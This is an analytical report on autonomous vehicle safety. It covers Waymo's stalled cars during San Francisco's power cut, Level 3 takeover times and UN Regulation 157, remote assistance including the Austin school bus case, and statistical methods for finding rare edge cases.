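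The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead describes the 63 as cars stuck in intersections, waiting for commands after mobile service failed. The remedy depends on the cause, because a lost connection requires a car that can act alone, whereas more staff might clear a backlog of requests. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection. If he is right, they could also have pulled over while queuing for an answer.

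Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. It told its cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back in waves, but the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm. A jam makes it harder to reach the kerb, and some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some cars may need to move before others can, which is difficult to arrange if the system treats each car as independent.

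### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

According to the city's records, Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department three times that day. An ambulance on its way to a call met a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo so that more units could get in. Another blocked Grant Avenue while an engine was heading for a fire. A dispatcher who called Waymo about that car was still on hold ten minutes later.

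Stopped Waymos also held up public transport in at least seven cases, once for 41 minutes. In total, the city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA admits it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. It also believes its records miss many incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency. The filing does not report any harm to patients from the delays.

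According to the filing, autonomous vehicles have interfered with fire crews on multiple occasions, not only during power cuts. Crews first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away.

A car blocking a lane on a city street may do almost no harm for 29 minutes, then a great deal when an ambulance arrives. A company can't assess each stop separately, because a power cut that stops hundreds of cars also increases the number of emergency calls. San Francisco's fire department received 58% more calls than usual over the day and night of the city's power cut.

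Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He also argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again at the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide rules on autonomous vehicles at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

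### Driverless trucks on the shoulder

A truck stopped on a motorway shoulder blocks fewer people, but traffic passes it at higher speed. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the nearest lane and recovery takes two hours, 2,000 will pass within a few metres of the truck.

When a truck stops, US rules normally require its driver to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to do this. On a divided highway, the farthest device stands about 200 feet (61 metres) behind the truck, which gives a driver approaching at 65 mph roughly two more seconds to react.

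Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the federal trucking regulator, FMCSA, granted an exemption in 2026 that lets Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted warning beacons when they stop on a highway shoulder. Land Line's publisher, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, opposes the exemption. The association's president, Todd Spencer, said that relaxing safety standards for the industry should alarm everyone on the highway. The Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption a "hall pass" for the technology.

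Beacons on the truck can start flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder to set them out. But a triangle can be placed before a bend or the brow of a hill, where approaching drivers can see it before the truck comes into view. A tall trailer may also hide a badly placed beacon from drivers directly behind, and if the truck's electrical system fails, the beacons depend on a backup supply.

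Land Line gives no crash figures for driverless trucks stopped on shoulders, so neither side's argument in its report is based on a measured risk. Such stops could soon become much more common. The developer Aurora plans to put another 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026 and wants 30,000 by 2030. If each of those 30,000 trucks stopped at the roadside once a month, they would make about 1,000 stops a day.

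### A safe default, or a risk for someone else?

The argument for stopping by default is that a stationary car adds no speed of its own to a collision and gives people time to find out what has happened. Stopping also has legal support. Nevada's definition of a minimal risk condition, which the NTSB quotes, requires a "reasonable safe state" and gives a complete stop as an example. The Cruise crash is the best evidence for this view. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would have blocked a lane on a Monday night instead of dragging the pedestrian.

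The opposing view is that stopping only moves the risk to others. In Scientific American, a researcher on autonomous systems asked whether stopping and staying put had been the safest thing for the Las Vegas shuttle to do. That collision is weak support for this view because it did so little damage. The power cut is much stronger support, because the people who waited longer for an ambulance or a fire engine had not chosen to ride in a Waymo and did not benefit from the cars' caution.

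Stopping is right when a car can't trust its sensors, because it may kill someone if it keeps driving. It is also right after a possible collision with a person. Stopping is much harder to defend when the car is only waiting for permission to do something it can usually do safely, especially if hundreds of other cars are waiting for the same reason.

Developers can make such waits less harmful. A car that needs confirmation at a dark signal should request it before entering the intersection, and it should be able to pull over to the kerb by itself if no answer comes within a minute or so. Waymo chose to make the waits less frequent by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they cross more decisively. That should prevent some of the jams, but it also removes a human check in cases where the software had low confidence, and Waymo has not published how often remote workers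 told a car not to go.

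## Can a person in the driver's seat take over in time?

A Level 3 car doesn't have to queue for a remote worker, because someone who can drive is already sitting behind the wheel. But that person may have been reading for half an hour when the takeover request comes. Before they can help, they have to

1. notice the alert and realise what it means,
2. look up at the road,
3. get their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals,
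4. work out what is happening ahead, alongside and behind, and
5. choose a manoeuvre and carry it out well.

The third step takes about the same time in most situations, probably because it is largely a reflex, according to research reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). The fourth varies far more, and researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually measure takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. A common definition of that input is turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches whatever it can't handle.

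### Starting to act and acting well

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while they worked on a visual task, half of them on a tablet. They had been told the system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. Then the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and the rest had 7. A separate group met the same crash while driving manually, with no alert.

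| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration combines braking and turning, so a higher figure means a more violent manoeuvre. Drivers who had been steering all along reacted more gently with 5 seconds than those taking over from automation did with 7. When given 7 seconds instead of 5, people also started to react later, and about half of the extra time passed before they touched the brake.

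At 120 km/h, a driver with the 5-second budget who braked after 2.06 seconds had 98 metres left before the wreck. Stopping at 6 m/s² takes 93 metres. A driver who reacted a fifth of a second later would have hit the wreck unless they braked harder or steered around it. Most drivers steered, but only a minority looked over their shoulder first. The middle lane was empty in the simulation, and Gold and colleagues point out that a vehicle in the blind spot could have turned these successful takeovers into collisions. Each group had only 5 to 15 usable results, so the averages are rough.

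People are much slower when nothing is forcing them to hurry. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control in non-emergency scenarios, sometimes while the drivers were reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Reading made responses slower and more variable. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers knew to expect another, whereas the owner of a real car might go weeks without one.

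Drivers may take over more slowly than they can, so the longest times don't show that anybody needed 25 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Across 129 studies with 4,556 participants, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the highest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

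A carmaker can do something about some of the influences they measured. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average, while watching something on a fixed screen added only about 0.3. Drivers took over 1.4 seconds faster when they could hear or feel the alert than when they could only see it. They were also a second faster the second time they took over. Because most of the studies tested each person under several conditions, this practice effect is a reason to distrust the averages.

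A carmaker needs to know how long the slowest drivers take more than how long the average driver takes. Suppose takeover times average 3.65 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.33, as the first steering inputs did in Gold's 7-second group. If they follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, about 2% of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds and one in 800 longer than 10. Seeing a wreck ahead would make most of those drivers react sooner, but not one who had fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't predict crashes or set a safe time budget. In some studies, participants who never reacted were left out of the average.

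Nearly all of these studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated that 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers took an average of only 1.14 seconds. However, drivers in manufacturers' test programmes are usually paid to watch the road, so they may already have been paying attention when they had to take over.

More recent simulator work suggests that people benefit from extra time even when they don't use it to start sooner. In a 2024 experiment at 60 km/h by Wu, Yao and colleagues, listed in a review by Liang and colleagues, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over in an average of 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds, respectively. Judged by takeover time alone, 7 seconds would be ample, but the experiment led to a recommendation of 15. Recommendations across the studies in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers disagree about what counts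 as a good takeover. If the request comes very early, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for Level 3 cars on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

While the system is driving, it must keep checking that the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. This should detect a sleeping driver, but somebody absorbed in a film also blinks and moves their head, so the checks can show that a person could respond without showing that they know what is on the road.

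For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry.

| Time after the request starts | What the car does |
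|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, turns off entertainment on its built-in screens and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more intense and includes vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
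| After stopping | Stays there until a person moves it |

The car may slow down during the first 10 seconds, but it shouldn't stop unless the situation requires it. The car can start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once if it or its driving system has a severe failure. The screen rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover the driver's own phone, and Zhang's results suggest that handheld devices cause the longest delays.

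Sudden hazards have separate rules. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent if the car can't avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car must then make an emergency manoeuvre by itself, using its full braking power if necessary, and it may swerve if that is safe. It can delay handing over control until the danger has passed. Allowing this delay is sensible given how Gold's drivers behaved, because a startled person who grabs the wheel halfway through the manoeuvre may do worse than the car.

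### Ten seconds to respond, five seconds of warning

Suppose the car can reliably recognise an obstacle 150 metres ahead. At 65 mph (105 km/h), it will reach the obstacle in 5.2 seconds, about half the time the regulation gives the driver to respond. The last column below assumes that the driver never responds and the car keeps its speed for 10 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Time to cover 150 m | Distance covered in 10 s | Distance to standstill |
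|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 9.0 s | 167 m | 201 m |
| 80 km/h | 6.8 s | 222 m | 284 m |
| 105 km/h | 5.2 s | 291 m | 396 m |
| 130 km/h | 4.2 s | 361 m | 524 m |

At every speed in the table, the car would reach the obstacle before the 10 seconds were up, so the regulation can't leave an obstacle like this to the driver. It requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane from any speed at which it is allowed to operate.

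A car travelling at 105 km/h can stop within the 150 metres by braking gently, at 2.8 m/s², if it starts straight away. If it holds its speed while it waits for the driver, after only 2.3 seconds it will need to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid the obstacle, which meets the regulation's definition of an emergency. The average driver in Zhang's data would not have touched the controls by then. The car should therefore begin to slow when it issues the request, as the regulation allows, rather than rely on the request alone to deal with the hazard.

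The dark road is worse because at 80 km/h the car had 1.7 seconds before it needed to brake hard for whatever lay 90 metres ahead, which is less than the average takeover time. Asking the driver to check every doubtful radar echo would also be self-defeating. With the sensor figures used earlier, radar and a camera with a clear view would contradict each other on about 1% of empty stretches of lane, and a driver who kept looking up to find an empty road would soon stop hurrying to respond.

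All of this assumes that the car detects the problem. The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over, which is difficult because the software may label a mattress as road. If it makes that mistake, it does not request a handover and the person keeps reading.

A takeover request is much more useful when the car can go slowly or wait. In the police traffic break on Interstate 280, for example, a person who looks up to see officers weaving across every lane may need several seconds to understand what is happening, and has that time if the car stays behind them. The same applies to the stranded drivers at the Woodside fire, where a person in the seat could have followed the officers' directions to the exit.

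### Supervising a Level 2 system is a different job

A Level 3 driver has to respond to an alarm, but a Level 2 driver may not get one and so has to keep watching for problems through hours in which nothing happens.

In the studies collected by Zhang and colleagues, Level 2 drivers took over in 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers at Level 3 and above. But the Level 2 drivers were in an experiment and had been told to monitor the road, which is very different from a familiar commute on which the system has worked perfectly for months. Within individual studies, drivers who got no takeover request were about 0.6 seconds slower than those who did, and a Level 2 driver gets no request when the car misses a hazard. In the Tesla crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA reviewed, if the car alerted the driver at all, it did so only immediately before the impact.

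Even someone employed to watch the road can stop watching, as the Tempe operator did. One case isn't enough to tell how common this is, but her figures can be used to help estimate how much time a distracted driver has to react. Suppose a driver looks away for a third of the time, as she did, and for 6 seconds at a stretch. If a hazard appears 5 seconds ahead at a random moment, there is a one in six chance that the driver will look up with less than 2 seconds left. Nobody would notice this risk on an ordinary trip, because the car drives just as well while the driver is looking at a phone. After a month without incident, the driver may even come to believe that looking away is safe.

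A more reliable system can make it harder for the driver to take over in time. Drivers have a reason to pay attention to a car that needs correcting every ten minutes, but watching it feels pointless if that happens once a year. Fewer errors may still make the car safer overall, but developers can't assume that the driver will catch the remaining errors as reliably as before.

### Level 3 cars so far

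Carmakers have brought Level 3 to market cautiously. In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency describes systems approved under Regulation 157 as among the first to let drivers safely hand over control to the car on motorway-type roads. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car driving faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. In October 2025, Schmidt and colleagues still described BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems as working only in traffic jams.

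One reason for starting there may be that stopping in the lane is far less dangerous in a jam than in fast traffic. At 60 km/h, the car needs only about 35 metres to stop at 4 m/s², and the vehicles around it are moving slowly too. At 130 km/h, the same braking takes 163 metres, and the car has to be able to reach the hard shoulder without help. It also needs to detect obstacles farther ahead and vehicles farther behind, which probably makes the sensors more expensive.

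The restriction also makes Level 3 harder to sell. A buyer pays for the extra equipment but is allowed to read only in traffic jams. A Level 2 system can steer on many more roads, though the driver remains responsible throughout. Uncertainty about who is liable when a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request may also deter carmakers.

The new UN regulation for driverless systems requires a manufacturer to present a structured argument that its system is safe (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A proposed amendment to Regulation 157 would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). If the amendment is adopted, a manufacturer could also design the car to reach a safe stop without anyone's help and let the person in the driver's seat take over only if they want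 to.

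## Can a remote worker decide for the car?

A car with nobody in the driver's seat can get help from a worker in an office, possibly on another continent. The car still does the driving in remote assistance, while in remote driving the worker steers, accelerates and brakes over the network.

Most companies allow only remote assistance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that Aurora's remote specialists can advise a driverless truck about something like an unusual road closure but cannot drive it. Aurora was one of seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned in February 2026. Tesla is an exception. According to its letter to Markey, a worker can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's workers can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a lane on a fast road,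 but by February 2026 nobody had used this outside training.

### From question to answer

Suppose cones block a car's usual lane at a hotel entrance. According to Motional's letter, the car stops, requests help and sends a remote worker its proposed plan and its view of the scene. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the cones. Motional's workers see images only from outside the car. Zoox's workers also receive the sounds the car picks up and its planned action.

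Waymo's requests go to a shared pool of workers, and software assigns each request to a free worker certified for that type of question. Most are multiple-choice, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026). The simplest are about whether the car is occupied or dirty, and the harder ones need a path around an obstacle. The car keeps processing new readings while it waits, and Waymo claims in its letter that its software resolves the vast majority of questions before anybody answers.

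When a remote worker's answer arrives, the car checks it against its latest readings. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested a route, and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

This check works well for paths, because the car can measure whether a cyclist is in the way, but much less well for questions about what a scene means. If the software requested help because it couldn't determine whether a bus's lights were flashing, it has little evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

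### Too slow for a sudden hazard

Waymo gives a typical one-way network delay of 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. It says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The times in the table are based on an assumed 0.3 seconds for the signal's round trip, plus either 3 or 10 seconds for the worker to read the scene and answer.

| Speed | Distance in 0.3 s (network only) | Distance in 3.3 s | Distance in 10.3 s |
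|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 6.7 m | 73 m | 229 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.5 m | 28 m | 86 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.3 m | 15 m | 46 m |
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.3 m | 3 m | 9 m |

On the dark road, if an answer took 3.3 seconds, the car would be only 17 metres from the source of the echo when it arrived, far too close to stop. A perfect network would leave less than 7 metres more. Remote help is too slow for sudden hazards because of the human reading time, which a faster connection can't shorten. If the car has already stopped, a 3.3-second delay does no harm unless somebody needs the space it is standing in.

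Remote driving is more sensitive to network delay because the worker has to keep correcting the steering from pictures that are out of date. According to research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's limit of 10 mph therefore makes sense. The office also criticises Waymo because its delay is two-thirds longer for workers abroad, but the difference is a tenth of a second, which matters little to a worker who needs several seconds to read the scene.

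### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.

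The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash. Waymo had finished installing its school-bus fix eight weeks earlier.

The car was right to stop, and staying there would have delayed it by a minute or two. The worker's answer then led it to commit a violation, which the car's check on that answer did not prevent. If the check is mainly for collision risk, it may have found none, because the lane past the bus may well have been empty.

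Markey's office asks whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. It seems unlikely that a missing licence or a slow connection explains the mistake. The Waymo workers without US licences are overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The bus's lights were already flashing before the car sent its question, so a normal delay of 0.15 seconds wouldn't matter. Perhaps the worker had a poor view of the bus, or was influenced by the drivers going past it. The NTSB's account doesn't include the worker's reasons, what was on their screen or how long they took.

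The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean either that it was some other kind of bus or that the lights were off. If the car had sent the two questions separately, the software could have compared each answer with its own detections. If a worker had then said that a yellow bus with stop arms was not a school bus, the answer would clearly have contradicted those detections.

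The NTSB published these facts in March 2026. In September its account was still marked preliminary and included no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027. The agency is also investigating a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

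### What companies have disclosed

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. They disclosed more about where their workers are and how fast the connection is.

| Company | Location of workers | One-way network delay | Can a worker move the car directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 0.10 to 0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s | No |
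| Motional | Nevada | 0.30 s to the worker, 0.08 s back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 0.20 s | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s abroad | Only forward at 2 mph, from a stop |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 0.33 s | No |

Waymo argues that the number of requests is not very informative, because its software resolves most of them without an answer. That is a fair objection, but Markey also asked how often a worker's input changes what the car does, and Waymo kept that confidential too.

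Waymo's staffing figures don't give the rate of requests either. It has about 70 workers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can give 8,400 an hour. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or some 24,000 miles an hour, so the workers could answer about one request for every 3 miles driven, but the true rate may be far lower.

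Only Motional gave any hint of a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If the number of sessions for other reasons had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by nearly nine-tenths, but Motional published only the percentages, not the number of sessions.

Politicians have focused on where the workers are. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill with standards for location, network delay, qualifications and reporting. The reporting rules would probably be the most useful part, since location rules would not have prevented the wrong answer from Michigan.

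### When hundreds of cars need an answer at once

A small staff can serve a large fleet because cars normally need help at different times. If 60 requests a minute reached Waymo's 70 workers and each took 30 seconds, an average of 30 workers would be busy. If the requests were independent, that number would typically vary by only about √30, or 5 to 6, so the company would almost never need all 70.

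A power cut removes the independence, much as a shared cause does for sensor errors. The 40 spare workers in this example can give 80 extra answers a minute. Let *N* be the number of cars affected, *c* the number of extra answers a minute, and *T* the average number of minutes a car drives between one answer and its next request. Once a queue has formed, each car gets an answer every *N*/*c* minutes. It drives for *T* of those minutes and waits for the rest:

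wait = *N*/*c* − *T*

If *T* is longer than *N*/*c*, no lasting queue forms. The table uses the 829 Waymos in the affected area during San Francisco's power cut. The other figures are assumptions, because Waymo has not published its request rates and gave the staffing figure two months after the power cut.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait with 80 extra answers a minute | Average wait with 160 |
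|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 2.4 minutes | No lasting queue |
| 12 minutes | No lasting queue | No lasting queue |

Getting from 80 to 160 would take another 40 trained workers within minutes. Real waits could also be longer, because only workers with the right certificate can take a given request and each stalled car may trap others behind it.

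Zoox monitors how busy its workers are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, transfers sessions to another centre or reduces the number of cars available for rides. Taking cars off the road reduces *N*, but only if the company does it before they are stuck. Waymo can also bring in more workers. Letting one answer serve many cars would take less work, because a worker who has confirmed that the power is out on a street wouldn't have to confirm it again for the next 20 Waymos, but a wrong answer would then reach all 20.

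*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a July 2026 federal proposal to set standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. To meet such a standard during a power cut, a company would need many more remote workers than on a normal day, or cars that can clear the road without waiting for a remote worker's answer.

### German and Californian rules

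Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, it must first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.

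The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. Even with approval, the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

The Californian requirements in the companies' letters deal more with who the workers are. Zoox says its training conforms to the California DMV's rules for remote operators, and Nuro says the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. California's rules for driverless testing also require a communication link between the car and a remote operator. Training and vetting should reduce mistakes, but the German law more specifically requires the worker to judge a manoeuvre and whether there is enough evidence to approve it.

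The German procedure applies when the car has to break a rule. In Austin, the worker's "No" made passing the bus appear legal, so a car that relied on that answer would have had no reason to ask for approval. If the car had asked, that might have helped, because a worker who has to approve driving past a bus has more reason to think about children than one who has to identify its lights.

### How much weight an answer should get

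Remote workers can help in ways that no sensor can. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica, a worker in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. A worker could also have phoned the police during the Woodside fire and learned that officers were leading traffic the wrong way. Most people can make sense of such scenes even if they have never seen one before.

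But a worker also makes mistakes, so the software should treat an answer as one more reading with an error rate. Suppose the car's own sensors give a 70% probability that a bus's signals are active, and workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.048, or a probability of about 4.5%.

That probability is low, but passing a loading school bus is far worse than waiting. If passing is 1,000 times worse, the car should stay put unless the probability is below about 0.1%. A second "No" from another worker would lower the probability to roughly that level, provided the two workers make their mistakes independently. They might not if both are looking at the same blurred image. The car could also keep waiting.

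When the possible harm is large, an answer that lets the car proceed should therefore need more support than a cautious one. Asking two workers every time would double the workload and lengthen the queue in a power cut, so it makes sense only for a few types of question, such as those about school buses. One answer should usually be enough at a dark traffic signal, because a long wait there can hold up an ambulance.

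Companies can also encourage careful answers by judging workers on speed only when delay matters. Waymo measures how often its workers are right and how long they take. Speed is valuable when a car is blocking a junction, but judging workers on it for a school-bus question encourages them to rush when a slow answer would do no harm.

A human check may be most valuable after a collision. Waymo says in its letter that an alert reaches a worker in about 0.1 seconds, but that the car is designed to pull over with or without the worker's confirmation. The car could therefore move before anyone has checked and drag a person trapped underneath, as happened in the Cruise crash. Waymo's software may be better at detecting someone under the car, though the letter doesn't describe how. A worker who checked the camera images before the car moved might notice a person the software had missed.

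## Can developers find and fix rare cases before they cause harm?

A remote worker can help only after a car has run into something it can't handle, and developers would rather find such cases beforehand. A large fleet has an advantage here, because a fix for one car's mistake goes out to all of them, but the numbers involved make the job harder than that suggests.

### The long tail in numbers

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare case and each comes up once in a billion miles. Together they come up once every 100,000 miles, so a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week meets about 60 a week. In a year it drives 312 million miles, which means it meets any one kind only 0.31 times on average. Its chance of meeting that kind at least once is

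1 − exp(−0.312) ≈ 27%

If engineers successfully fix every kind of rare case the fleet meets that year, they will repair about 2,700 separate faults, and the weekly count will fall from 60 to 44.

Some kinds of case are rarer than others. Suppose that 100 fairly common kinds produce half of the cases, and 50,000 kinds, each arising once in 10 billion miles, produce the other half.

| Cases per week | All kinds equally rare | A few common kinds, many very rare ones |
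|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After 1 year of fixes | 44 | 29 |
| After 2 years | 32 | 28 |
| After 5 years | 13 | 26 |

In the right-hand column, the first year looks very successful because the engineers eliminate all the common kinds of case. Their work over the next four years removes only about three more cases a week. A company that judged its progress by the first year would badly underestimate how many cases remained.

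Fixes remove many more cases when they generalise. Suppose the 10,000 kinds again occur at equal rates, but form 1,000 families of ten, so that fixing one member fixes the other nine. The fleet meets each family about three times a year, and a year of fixes removes 96% of the cases. Without generalisation, the same result would take ten times as much driving. Fixes can also make the cars less safe. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars more likely to drive off in front of a school bus.

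Even if every fix works, the engineers in this example learn of each kind of rare case only when a car encounters it. A bigger fleet encounters each kind sooner, but more cars can make the same mistake before the engineers fix it.

### What a clean record can prove

Engineers can put an upper limit on how often an event happens even if they have never observed it. If an event has a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is exp(−λ*n*). That chance is 5% when λ*n* is about 3. So after *n* miles without the event, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

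If the fleet drives 312 million miles in a year without the event, that shows only that the event is rarer than about once in 104 million miles. Showing that it is rarer than once in a billion miles would take 3 billion miles without the event, or nearly ten years of driving at that rate.

The rule of three deals with one kind of event that somebody has thought of. For kinds that nobody has thought of, there is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking:

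P(the next case is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all cases seen

After a year, the fleet in the first example has logged about 3,120 cases, and about 2,284 kinds have appeared exactly once. The estimate is 2,284/3,120, or 73%, which matches the share of the problem the engineers haven't addressed. They can calculate it without knowing that there are 10,000 kinds. In the uneven example the estimate is 48%, which would show the company that its good first year was misleading.

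Both methods assume that cases are independent and that conditions stay the same. Neither assumption holds for long in a fleet that keeps adding cities and changing its software. Mistakes are also not independent when one set of cones can cause every passing car to make one, so seven mistakes at one closure are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Both methods also assume that somebody notices every case, including repeats of a kind that engineers believe they have fixed.

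Another weakness of Good–Turing is that somebody must decide when two cases are the same kind. Engineers will soon stop finding new kinds if they file every blocked lane under "closure", whereas almost every case will be new if they treat each arrangement of cones as its own kind. The sensible test is whether one fix would cover both cases, but engineers often learn this only after trying the fix.

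### Where developers look

Fleet data mining is the search for rare cases in recordings from the road. Nobody can watch all the recordings, so software looks for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, an object's label that kept changing or a request for help from a remote worker. Engineers also run new software on old recordings and look for moments where it would have driven differently.

Such searches find cases where the car showed some sign of difficulty. A car that mistakes a gap between two cones for an open lane may drive through it smoothly and with high confidence. To find that mistake, a company needs information from outside the car, such as a complaint from a road crew or a list of planned closures to compare with the car's route.

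Once engineers have a case, they can store it in a scenario database and test every new release against it. The stored case usually has adjustable parameters, such as the spacing of the cones, the light and the speed of traffic. Ten parameters with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. Testing every pair of values takes only about 40 well-chosen runs, because each run covers many pairs. But Koopman's example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian combines four values, and testing every combination of four values takes at least 625 runs.

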